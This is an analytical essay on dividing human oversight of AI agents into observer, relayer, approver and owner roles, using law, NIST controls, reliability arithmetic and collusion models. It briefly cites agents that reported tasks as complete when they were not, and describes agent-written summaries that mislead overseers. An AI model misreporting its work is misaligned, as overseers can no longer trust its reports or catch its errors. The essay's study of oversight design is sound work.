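# Does splitting oversight roles across several people strengthen or dilute human control of AI agents?

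## Four oversight roles and the ways to divide them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools to act, for example to run commands on a server or send payments. Human oversight of an agent means that people watch what it does, can stop it, and answer for the result. One person can do all of this, or an organisation can divide the work. Accountants have long separated certain duties to make fraud and mistakes harder, and many banks want two signatures on a large transfer. But psychologists have found that people often put in less effort when they share a task. Adding overseers could therefore strengthen or dilute human control of an AI agent, probably depending on how the organisation divides the work.

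Suppose a software company lets an AI agent tidy up its cloud account, and the agent asks permission to delete a database that looks idle but is actually the live production database, which holds customers' orders. Someone has to notice the mistake, someone has to tell a person who can refuse the request, that person has to refuse in time, and someone has to explain afterwards what happened. A company can give all four jobs to one engineer or divide them among four people.

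### What each role requires

| Role | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Observer: watches what the agent does and notices problems | What the agent can reach, how it normally behaves, and that this database took an order two minutes ago | See the commands and the state of the database directly, and raise an alarm |
| Relayer: passes information or orders between the observer, the approver and the agent | Which facts the decision turns on, and who is on duty | Reach the approver before the command runs, with those facts intact |
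| Approver: can permit or stop the action | What the deletion would destroy, and whether a usable backup exists | Refuse without asking a superior first, and actually halt the agent |
| Owner: answers for the outcome | Why the agent has its access, and who holds the other roles | Change the access, the rules or the staffing, or withdraw the agent |

The relayer is the easiest of the four roles to overlook. If the observer writes "the agent wants to delete the orders database, last write two minutes ago" and the relayer shortens this to "the agent wants to free up storage", the approver may well say yes, which would be sensible given what they were told. This problem doesn't arise when one engineer holds all four roles, because nothing has to be relayed.

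The EU's 2024 AI Act lists abilities that roughly match the table. Under Article 14(4), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking other available information. These are the abilities of an observer and an approver. The list does not include relaying or answering for the outcome. It also does not specify whether each overseer needs every ability or whether several overseers may divide them, and a four-way split depends on this.

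*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being answerable for an outcome from being blameworthy for it. A person is answerable when others may demand reasons from them, and blameworthy when resentment or reproach would be fitting. If the database is deleted, for example, the owner might justify the deletion (the data was obsolete, and nothing went wrong) or excuse it (the deletion was a mistake, but nobody could reasonably have known that the label on the database was false). The question of blame arises only if neither reply succeeds.

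Baum and colleagues also hold that answerability is strict, meaning that it does not depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker has argued, by contrast, that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid in the situation at hand, so nobody can answer for an unforeseeable harm. Baum and colleagues reply, following earlier work by Kiener, that the opportunity can come earlier. The owner may not have been able to foresee this deletion, but could have limited the agent's access months ago, and that was already a chance to guard against harms of this type. The reply is persuasive for an owner who controls the agent's access, but much weaker for one whose name merely appears on a form.

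Baum and colleagues write that responsibility "is not a pie." In their view, the person an agent works for and the company that built it can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so one party's share does not shrink when another joins. If the same held among four overseers, adding people would not dilute anyone's responsibility. But Baum and colleagues analyze responsibility only for a single person in charge, and they expressly leave aside cases in which several people share the oversight. Their claim is also about what people owe one another, and it would take experiments to show how people behave when they know that three colleagues are also involved.

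One condition from the philosophical literature on meaningful human control is harder to meet when oversight is divided. It requires at least one human, somewhere in the design or operation of the system, who understands what the system can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. A lone engineer may meet this condition without trying, but four people can fail to meet it if the observer understands the agent and the owner only signs off.

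### Segregation of duties and the four-eyes principle

Accountants have their own version of this split, called segregation of duties. In its textbook form, different people authorise a transaction, record it, hold the assets, and reconcile the records with what is really there. For example, when a company pays a supplier, a manager approves the invoice, a clerk enters it in the books, a treasurer controls the bank account, and a fourth employee compares the bank statement with the books at the end of the month. The clerk can't pay an invented supplier, and if the treasurer pays a friend, the bank statement will show a payment that matches no invoice.

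Computing departments have adopted separation of duties too. The Missouri Office of Administration's policy *CC Separation of Duties* lists development, testing, administration and security as functions that different people should perform. *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of the P-SSCRM framework for software supply chain risks, gives the example of a contracted developer who writes code but cannot move it into production.

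In the database example, the agent plays the treasurer's part because it holds the credentials that make deletion possible, and the approver authorises the deletion. But if the approver reads a summary that the agent wrote, the agent both carries out the action and keeps the record of it, which an accountant would object to. This is a practical problem, because agents' reports can be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a test of deployed agents in which some reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it wasn't. Having the database keep its own log, and a person compare that log with the agent's report, would restore the separation.

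The four-eyes principle requires at least two people to agree before an action goes ahead. Unlike segregation, which gives people different jobs, it has them make the same decision. Organisations often use the two together.

Both rules are meant to catch honest errors and prevent abuse, and these purposes make different demands on the second person. Two controls in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show what catching errors requires. Under the guidance reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, two qualified individuals approve and implement a change to a computer system. Both have the skill to judge whether it correctly implements what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for it. The other control is close to the running example. According to myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization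 For Deletion Or Destruction*, only two qualified people acting together can delete backup information, and they must be able to tell whether the deletion fits the organisation's policies. To catch errors, the second person has to understand the action being approved, so a signature from someone who cannot read a database log adds very little.

Preventing abuse requires less skill but more separation between people's duties. NIST's control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", addresses the abuse of legitimate privileges. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, it helps reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", and it involves keeping staff who administer access rights from also administering audits. The longer extract in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* adds that organisations should consider all their systems together, since a breach of the rule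 can span several of them. A fair example is an engineer who has no delete rights in the database but can edit the agent's instructions.

The words "without collusion" limit what the control offers. P-SSCRM's text goes further and describes separation as a way to prevent collusion. That seems too strong, because separation makes a wrongdoer need an accomplice but does not stop them from finding one.

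### Veto, chain and duplication

How much control the four people have depends on who can stop the deletion and what happens if nobody acts, which an organisation chart listing their names doesn't settle.

In a veto design, any one of the overseers can stop the action. Suppose both the observer and the approver must agree to the deletion. If the observer sees that the database is live and refuses, the deletion does not happen, even if the approver is distracted. The four-eyes principle is a veto design with two people. The drawback is that a nervous observer can also block every harmless clean-up.

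In a chain design, an action is stopped only if each person in turn does their part. In this version, the deletion will run at six o'clock unless someone halts it. The observer sees the request but can't stop it, so they write to the relayer, who has to pass the warning to the approver, who has to act on it. A missed alert, an unread message or an approver who assumes the problem is being handled is enough to lose the database. Each person in the chain is a point where the warning can get stuck, though the company may believe it has several layers of protection.

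Plain duplication adds a second person to a role and changes nothing else. For example, two observers watch the agent and report to the same relayer. This raises the chance that someone notices the live database, but it does nothing about the unread message. Even the improvement in noticing may be small if both observers read the same summary, or if one already knows that the other saw no problem, because they are then likely to miss the same things. A second look adds most when it is an independent check, meaning that the person making it doesn't know another checker's result or rely on the same summary. A short probability calculation can show how much protection each design adds or removes.

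Changing one default can move the same four people from a chain to something much closer to a veto design. If the agent needs an explicit yes before it deletes anything, the company loses an afternoon because of the unread message, but it loses its orders if the agent may proceed unless it receives a no.

Requiring two people to agree can cause problems when the action they must approve is stopping the agent. If the deletion has begun and company policy requires two people to agree before anyone interrupts a running agent, either person's absence lets the deletion continue. NIST gives a similar caution about dual authorisation, its term for requiring the approval of two authorised individuals. It says organisations should consider the risk of such mechanisms where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. A company can require two people to permit a deletion and only one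 to stop it.

### What could go wrong, and how to measure control

People who design divided oversight worry about two failures, collusion and diffusion of responsibility. Collusion is a secret agreement between people who are supposed to check each other. For example, an observer might agree to stay silent about a deletion that the approver wants for private reasons. Diffusion of responsibility happens when each person feels less duty to act because others could act too. The observer, the relayer and the approver might all see the request and each leave it to the others.

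To find out whether a split helps, an organisation can measure the catch rate, the share of harmful actions or faults that the overseers detect and stop. The measure should count only those that are stopped as well as detected, because in a chain design the observers may notice nearly everything while the approver stops very little. The organisation also needs to measure the false-stop rate, the share of harmless actions that the overseers block, because a company that refuses every request has a perfect catch rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 deletion requests are harmful, and that the overseers stop 8 of the harmful ones and 99 of the harmless ones. The catch rate is 80% and the false-stop rate is 10%, but only 8 of the 107 stops were warranted. After a year of mostly unwarranted stops, an approver may start to approve requests with little scrutiny.

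The catch rate is hard to measure because nobody counts the harmful actions that every overseer missed. One way to estimate it is to plant known faults and see how many the overseers find. Delay is easier to record, but the harm it causes varies enormously. Deleting an idle database can wait until Monday, but overseers may have only seconds to stop a deletion that is already running.

A company could test whether someone can answer for the outcome by picking one of the agent's past actions and asking who can explain why it was allowed, what records they would rely on, and what chance they had to prevent harm beforehand. The result can't be reduced to a rate, but if four people each name one of the others, the split has failed on this measure, even if no database was ever lost.

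### Who requires a split

The EU AI Act specifies how many overseers are needed in only one rule, Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces in camera footage. Before the organisation using the system acts on a match or bases a decision on it, two or more people must each check the match separately and agree that it is right. All of them must be competent, trained and authorised to do so. This is a veto design, because either person can withhold confirmation. According to Recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because an incorrect match has significant consequences for the person concerned. Although the two checks must be separate, the recital allows both verifiers to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator.

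The two-person requirement has a wide exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, and police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems. The requirement will not take effect until 2 December 2027, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law from July. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

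None of this would apply to the company with the database. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that "agent" is not a legal category in the Act and that an agent's duties depend on its field of use, its actions and the people it affects. They classify a recruitment agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so the general oversight duties of Article 14 apply. They list no high-risk classification for agents that write code and manage infrastructure, but they do list transparency duties and, where the code goes into certain products, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

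NIST's catalogue comes closer. US federal agencies must apply it, and other organisations can choose to. Its baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems include AC-5, but each organisation decides which duties to separate under that control. Each organisation also chooses which commands need two approvals under the dual authorisation control, AC-3(2), so deleting the production database needs two people only if that command is on the organisation's list.

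NIST has also been planning versions of these controls for AI agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last changed on 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The page still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. For now, a security officer who wants to apply AC-5 to an agent has to work out how to do so alone.

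The broadest statement specifically about agents came from researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026. Their consensus report, which followed in July, includes human oversight among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It recommends structured human decisions at defined points, with scrutiny that matches the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Deleting live customer data would surely require such a decision. The report does not recommend approving every step, partly because people who get too many requests start approving them without looking. The principle assigns tasks to the developers of agents and the organisations that use them, but it does not set a number of overseers or divide the roles among individuals. The report has no legal force, and its drafters call their findings exploratory.

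All of these texts record what somebody requires or recommends, which is not evidence that the arrangement works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why such evidence is hard to get. An assessor can compare documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy with a standard or a threshold, but the usual methods of compliance testing do not easily work for effective human oversight. Baum and colleagues worry that records of oversight can give an appearance of control whether or not anyone exercises it. An auditor at the software company could confirm within minutes that two names are on the deletion order, but would need much longer to find out whether the second person opened the database before signing.

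## The arithmetic of adding a second overseer

An auditor who sees two names on a deletion order learns very little about how often the company would catch a bad deletion. That depends largely on whether one refusal is enough to stop it, and we can calculate the difference with basic probability.

### One refusal or an unbroken chain

Suppose that an overseer working alone stops 90% of the harmful requests an agent makes. Call this catch rate p, so that the overseer misses a share 1 − p, here 10%. In a veto design, a harmful deletion gets through only if the observer and the approver both miss it. If their misses are independent, so that one person's miss makes the other's no more likely, this happens in 10% of 10% of cases. The pair's catch rate is

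1 − (1 − p)²

which comes to 99%. A third person with the same power to refuse would raise it to 99.9%.

In a chain design, the catch rate is the product of the success rates of the observer, the relayer and the approver. If each succeeds 90% of the time, the catch rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A company using this design would lose more databases than one relying on a single engineer with a 90% success rate. To match that engineer, each of the three people would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time.

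Extra people help a chain less than one might expect. A second observer raises the chance of noticing a problem to 99%, but the chain's overall success rate only rises from 73% to 80%. Even an observer who never missed anything would bring it only to 81%, because the relayer and the approver would still lose almost a fifth of the warnings. Six people in two separate chains would succeed about 93% of the time. The same six would do better if either observer could alert either relayer, and either relayer could reach either approver. Each step would then work 99% of the time and the whole chain 97%, which is still worse than two people who can each say no.

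### How much effort a pair can afford to lose

These sums treat overseers like spare pumps, which work just as hard when there is another pump next to them. People may not. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it, and it lowers the catch rate of each member of a pair from p to some smaller number q. The pair still does better than one person alone as long as 1 − (1 − q)² is greater than p, which means that q has to stay above

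1 − √(1 − p)

For p = 90%, this floor is about 68%, so each person can become much less careful before the company would have been better off with a single overseer.

Good overseers have a thinner margin, meaning their catch rate can fall less before a pair does worse than one person alone. Someone who catches half of all harmful requests alone could drop to 29% in a pair, losing about two fifths of their catch rate, and the pair would still catch half. Someone who catches 99% alone can drop only to 90%. A second person is therefore most likely to do harm where the first was already excellent. A chain has no margin, because the individual rates are multiplied and any loss of effort lowers the result. Three people who each slip from 90% to 80% stop only 51% of harmful requests.

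In the best-known argument of this kind, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in 2004 that hiring more guards could make a nuclear site less secure. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's model of shirking, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied with a version in which each new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by a percentage of its current level. The formula for independent overseers then gives the following results for the whole force.

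| Guards | Sagan: each loses 15 points per newcomer | Bunn: each loses 15% of current level | Bunn: each loses 5% of current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column, so Sagan's example is a poor argument against having two overseers, though a reasonable warning against five. The collapse to zero comes entirely from subtracting a fixed number of points. In the 15% version, the force peaks at five guards and does worse than a single guard only with fourteen or more.

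Bunn considers the percentage version more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think guards stop being useful after the first few. This is weak evidence, since Sagan's complaint was that such people misjudge what extra guards do. But Bunn also gives a reason why effectiveness might rise with numbers. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. Similarly, an observer might find it easier to refuse a senior colleague's request if someone else was refusing too.

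Bunn accepts that it is wrong to treat guards as components that don't affect one another. He adds that a site may put more guards on duty at once by making the same guards work longer hours, which leaves them tired. The software company could easily make this mistake by requiring a second approval for every request without hiring anyone, which would double the number of requests each approver has to read.

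Besides shirking, another of Sagan's three mechanisms is that an extra component can introduce a fault that disables the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, retells his example of aircraft engines, in which a second engine protects against the loss of the first but can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine stops on 100 flights in 100,000 and catches fire on one, and that the plane can fly on any one engine. A single-engined plane crashes on about 101 flights in 100,000, a twin on 2.1, and a plane with three engines on 3.0, so adding the third engine increases the risk. Among guards, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who works for the attackers. Sagan's remaining mechanism, overcompensation, is that people take more risks when they believe a backup will protect them.

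Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms in a simple model of a security force. Infiltrators made hiring more guards backfire. Shirking mostly wasted effort and worsened the infiltration problem, while overcompensation alone did not make hiring backfire. The infiltrator result follows largely from his assumption that the ability to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. An organisation that added supervisors along with guards would presumably do better.

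### Misses with a common cause

Even two people who work as hard as ever may fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes a simple way to model it in its handbook on assessing risk at power plants. Let m be the share of harmful requests that each overseer misses, and let β (beta) be the fraction of those misses whose cause affects everyone at once. Each person then misses βm for the common reason and (1 − β)m for reasons of their own. A harmful request gets past the pair if the common cause strikes or if both happen to slip separately, so their joint miss rate is roughly

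βm + ((1 − β)m)²

With m = 10% and β = 30%, this is 3% plus 0.49%, or about 3.5%. Independent overseers would miss 1%. The next table shows the effect of the company adding more people who can each refuse.

| Overseers | Missed per 1,000 harmful requests, β = 0 | β = 10% | β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 35 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 |

The columns for β = 10% and β = 30% level off almost immediately, because adding people cannot push the miss rate below βm. Jones (2025) makes the same point about hardware in a NASA conference presentation, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*. He estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures and concludes that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

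A second overseer is still worth having in most cases. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, criticise programme managers who expect a redundant component to halve the chance of failure, since such components rarely fail independently. But halving is a modest expectation for two overseers who each miss 10%. If their misses were independent, adding the second would cut misses tenfold, and the gain shrinks to a halving only when β, the share of each overseer's misses that come from a common cause, reaches about 47%.

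A summary written by the agent is an obvious common cause. Suppose the observer and the approver both rely on a note that describes the database as idle storage, and in 3 of every 100 harmful requests the note omits the one fact that would have alarmed them. Both will approve those three, however carefully they read. Each also wrongly approves 7 of the other 97, for reasons such as tiredness or haste, but these are rarely the same requests. Together, these errors produce the 3.5%. The note is also most likely to mislead when a request is harmful, because an agent that has mistaken a live database for an idle one will probably describe it as idle. A company that measured β on ordinary requests would therefore underestimate it.

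Specialists in human reliability have studied the same problem among nuclear plant operators. In a conference paper, *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace linked errors to a misunderstanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Operators who misdiagnose a fault from the same instrument readings are likely to get everything that follows from the diagnosis wrong too. A first error makes a second more likely if the first person misunderstood the situation, but not if that person understood it and merely pressed the wrong key.

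Whaley and Kelly doubt that a different crew or a long interval guarantees independence, because people in one organisation can share a mindset. They trust new information more, if it is strong enough to change someone's understanding and nobody explains it away. This suggests that the company with the database should spend money on a second source of information before another reader. If the approver opens the database's own log while the observer reads the agent's note, an omission in the note will no longer mislead both of them.

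*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), written for the NRC, calls a link through common procedures or mental models a cognitive dependency. Complete dependency is the extreme case, in which the first failure always leads to the second. This corresponds to β = 100%, so the pair misses exactly what one person would. A company comes close to this if its approver signs whatever the observer has signed.

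Separation seems to help, at least with machinery. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Its database records failures unit by unit, so the true share is uncertain, but the agency took the result as a sign that failures are less strongly linked between units than within one.

Loafing and common causes also compound each other. With β at 30%, each of two overseers must catch about 76%, up from 68%, for the pair to match one who catches 90% alone. Two people who each slackened to 75% would together catch 94% if their misses were independent, but slightly less than 90% if three in ten of their misses had a common cause.

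### The price in false stops

If either of two overseers can block a request, and each independently blocks 5% of harmless requests by mistake, together they block 9.75% of harmless requests (1 − 0.95²), nearly twice the rate of a single overseer.

The tradeoff from adding a second overseer depends on how rare harmful requests are. Take 1,000 deletion requests, of which 10 are harmful. One overseer stops 9 of the harmful requests and blocks about 50 harmless ones. Two overseers stop 9.9 and block about 97. On average, the second overseer prevents 0.9 more harmful deletions and adds 47 false stops, or about 52 for each additional catch. That many false stops is acceptable if a mistake could lose the customers' orders, but far too many if the agent is only renaming a file.

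Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out the general form of this trade-off. In their model, two fallible people screen an organisation's good and bad projects and tell each other only whether they approve. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs both approvals. In a polyarchy it needs only one, and a project that one person rejects goes to the other. If p is now the probability that one person approves a project, rather than the probability of catching, a hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). A hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects, and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

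Their "hierarchy" is a veto design, although the word may suggest a chain of command. Their polyarchy has the same arithmetic as a two-step chain, since a project fails only if both people reject it. A company might create a polyarchy by accident if it lets an agent ask a second approver after the first has refused. Two approvers who would each catch 90% of harmful requests would then catch only 81% between them.

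To decide which form is better, Sah and Stiglitz ask what the organisation should do when its two reviewers disagree. Let a be the fraction of projects that are good, x₁ the gain from a good one and x₂ the loss from a bad one, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that one person approves a good and a bad project. The hierarchy is better when

a·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − a)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂)

The left side is proportional to what the organisation loses by rejecting good projects on a split vote, and the right side to what it saves by rejecting bad ones. In the database example, a is 99%, p₁ is 95% and p₂ is 10%, so the condition holds when the harm from a harmful deletion is more than about 52 times the benefit of a harmless one. This is the same threshold as before because one person deciding alone approves with probability p, which is exactly halfway between p² and p(2 − p), the probabilities under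 the two forms. If reviewers cost nothing and don't affect each other, a second one is always worth adding, provided that the organisation makes the right choice about who wins a disagreement.

Sah and Stiglitz also cover committees, in which a project needs at least k approvals from n members. The next table applies their formula to overseers who each catch 90% of harmful requests and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones.

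| Who can stop the action | Catch rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 90% | 5% |
| Either of two | 99% | 9.75% |
| Two, only if both refuse | 81% | 0.25% |
| Any of three | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Three, if at least two refuse | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| Three, only if all refuse | 72.9% | 0.01% |

A majority vote of three is the only arrangement here that improves on one person in both columns. It takes three people's time for every request, so it probably suits actions that are both dangerous and common, where a simple veto would block too much useful work. In a later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists weigh the gains from more evaluation against its cost and derive the best size for each form.

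Sah and Stiglitz argue that an organisation with enough reviewers, suitably arranged, could screen projects perfectly even if each reviewer's judgement were only slightly better than chance, and that only the cost prevents this. The result comes from multiplying the reviewers' error rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent. If every reviewer reads the same misleading note, extra reviewers repeat the mistake. Sah and Stiglitz also leave out incentives, so nobody in their model works less because a colleague is also reviewing.

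### The two missing numbers

A company using these formulas would need data on how much effort falls and how much errors overlap, because theory doesn't provide either number. Bunn wrote that no public data existed on how strong Sagan's effects were at different sizes of guard force. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a review of human checks in high-hazard industries, found widespread confidence in them despite a lack of evidence that they work. The 90% used here is also an assumption, and people who review agents' commands may catch far less.

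At least one laboratory study gives figures to compare with the floor for effort. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) found that people fully checked an automated system in 78% of trials when alone and in 59% when they believed they had a partner. For a solo rate of 78%, the floor is 53%, the rate each partner needs for the pair to match one person working alone. At 59% the pair still does better, but not by much, and checking the system doesn't guarantee catching an error.

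A company could estimate the overlap by planting harmful requests and counting how many both overseers miss. Say it plants 200, each overseer misses 20, and 7 of these misses are on the same requests. The joint miss rate is 3.5%, which implies a β of 30%. But with only seven joint misses, the usual 95% margin of error would allow a β anywhere from about 5% to about 70%. A tighter estimate would take many more planted requests, and the overseers would have to be unaware of them. Bunn, who proposed using mock attacks to measure how guard forces of different sizes perform, pointed out that guards know when a test is under way, so it is likely to hide problems such as shirking.

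## How incentives lead overseers to collude or leave the work to others

The formulas for pairs and chains cover only requests that observers miss by accident. But an observer may see that the orders database is live and still say nothing, either because someone rewards them for staying silent or because they expect a colleague to speak up. Economists have models of both cases.

### The price of one overseer's silence

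In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of an organisation with three layers. An employer (the "principal") lacks the time or knowledge to watch a worker (the "agent", here a person or a firm, not software), so a supervisor does it. The worker profits from something the employer doesn't know, for example that the job is easier than it looks, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of it. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it, and the worker will pay the supervisor to do so, up to the amount the worker would lose if exposed.

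The employer can respond by rewarding the supervisor for reporting. The reward has to be at least as large as the biggest bribe is worth to the supervisor. That is usually less than the worker would spend on the bribe, because secret payments may have to be made in favours instead of cash and neither side can sue if the other cheats.

Suppose an engineer at the software company has been stealing customers' refunds, and the orders database contains the proof. The engineer edits the AI agent's instructions so that it proposes the deletion, and the observer notices. Hiding the evidence is worth $10,000 to the engineer, the observer receives only 80% of the value of any bribe, and the company pays $5,000 for reporting. The engineer can offer a bribe worth up to $8,000 to the observer, more than the company's reward, so the observer keeps quiet.

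If two observers each hold the evidence and either can report it, the engineer has to bribe both. They want at least 10 in total, but the engineer's 10 is worth only 8 to them, so the deal fails. If the evidence instead has to pass from the observer through the relayer to the approver, any of the three can suppress it, so the engineer needs to bribe only one and can choose whoever will accept the least. Adding people therefore raises the total bribe needed in a veto design, where any one of them can report, but in a chain it gives the engineer more people to approach.

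The example slightly overstates the benefit of a second observer. If the company pays both rewards in cash, it spends 10 whenever both report, while a single observer with a reward slightly above 8 would also have resisted the bribe. The case for two observers is stronger if the 5 represents motives each of them already has, such as conscience or the fear of losing a good job.

A worker can also pay a supervisor not to look in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this kind of collusion to Tirole's model and find that the employer can ignore it if monitoring takes little effort and is likely to produce information. When monitoring takes a lot of effort, an overseer who has agreed not to look will be hard to tell from one who is lazy.

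### Separate regulators

Tirole's original model has only one supervisor. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) studied what happens when a government splits supervision of a firm among several regulators it can't trust. They found that the split can reduce each regulator's room to make private deals with the firm and leave society better off.

Laffont (2000) explains in *Multiregulation and Development* that a regulator who reports what they know makes the other regulator's silence worthless to the firm, but ignores this effect when deciding whether to report, which the government can exploit. A related model in the same paper, which Laffont wrote with Mathieu Meleu, shows where the saving comes from.

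Suppose again that a bribe is worth 8, and that two sources of evidence each independently reveal the truth 60% of the time when there is something to find. A single regulator with both sources finds the truth 84% of the time and needs a reward of 8 each time, which costs the government 6.72 on average. If each source goes to a different regulator instead, both find the truth in 36% of cases, and bribing one of them achieves nothing because the other will report. The government therefore only has to reward a regulator who reports alone, which happens in 48% of cases and costs 3.84 on average.

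The calculation depends on each regulator deciding whether to take a bribe before learning what the other has found. If the two can coordinate, they can sell their joint silence for 8, and the average cost goes back up to 6.72. Laffont and Martimort separately assume that regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics.

The main weakness of all such arguments is that they assume the separated regulators will not collude with each other. Laffont calls this assumption naive, and perfect collusion would put the government back where it was with one regulator. He thinks a government can make collusion difficult by controlling what each regulator can find out, because it's hard to strike a bargain with someone when you don't know what they know. But he concedes that this makes separation less valuable.

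In his model with Meleu, overlap between the regulators is an advantage. If both always found the truth together, still 84% of the time, neither would hold evidence alone, and the government would not need to pay rewards. Two overseers who hold the same proof are harder to bribe, but the lesson about common causes was that a company catches more errors when its overseers miss different things. The company could let both of them read the database's own log and also give each a separate source of information.

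### Auditors who check each other

An employer might do better to bring in someone from outside. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may take bribes from the manager they audit, with external auditors, who are expensive but assumed to be honest. The best contract may include random external audits. Suppose the observer risks a penalty worth 30 if an external auditor discovers the lie. The bribe was worth 3 more than the reward, so auditing slightly more than one case in ten would make taking the bribe unprofitable on average.

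They also find that a heavier punishment for the manager can backfire, because it raises the bribe the manager is willing to offer. If exposure costs the engineer 20 instead of 10, the engineer can offer bribes worth 16, which is now enough to buy off two observers with rewards of 5 each.

Some organisations can't use outsiders, and Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, give the example of the US tax service, whose confidentiality rules keep outside auditors away from tax returns. Their solution is to send two auditors, both open to bribes, and compare the reports. If the reports differ, the one who told the truth can prove it and receives a reward, while the liar receives a punishment. If the reports agree, neither happens. The manager has 10 to spend and needs both auditors, so each can expect a bribe of 5. With a reward and a punishment of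 6 each, an auditor faces these payoffs:

| | The other auditor tells the truth | The other auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 6 |
| Take the bribe and lie | −1 | 5 |

Each auditor does better by telling the truth, whether or not the other one does. Both therefore report honestly, so the employer never has to pay the reward, and the only expense is the second auditor's salary.

This arrangement seems so effective that Kofman and Lawarrée ask why organisations don't use it more. They mainly point to the cost of doubling the staff. They add that the two auditors must be unable to communicate, and that repetition makes collusion more likely. Both problems would arise with two approvers who share an office and review hundreds of requests a month.

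To save money, an employer could send the second auditor only some of the time. Suppose the employer does so in half the cases in which the first auditor reports nothing wrong, the reward is 9, and neither auditor knows who went first. Then bribes of 3 to about 6.7 each can get both auditors to lie, however severe the punishment, because auditors who expect each other to lie don't expect to be caught. Always telling the second auditor that they are second doesn't solve the problem either.

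The employer can deter collusion by telling only some second auditors that they are second, without letting the manager know which ones. An auditor who knows they are second also knows that the first auditor lied, and can earn 9 by reporting it. They will therefore want a bribe of at least 9, which the manager can't afford on top of the first bribe. In this example, if the employer tells half of the second auditors, a punishment worth a little more than 21 is enough to rule out collusion.

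A company should be careful about copying this, because Kofman and Lawarrée assume that auditing takes no effort and always uncovers the truth. Under those assumptions, telling someone that a colleague has already passed the request can only make lying riskier. But a real approver told this may conclude that there is nothing left to check.

### What separation costs

Besides paying a second salary, the company may have to reward observers who would have been honest anyway. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that an employer who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes. If nine observers in ten would never take a bribe, the company rewards all ten to stop one from taking bribes. Tolerating some collusion may be cheaper, although the dishonest auditors then weaken deterrence.

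*Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure* reaches a similar conclusion about controls inside a firm. When employees can easily collude, adding a control can raise output but still leave the employer and employees with less in total, because of the cost of dealing with the collusion that the control makes possible.

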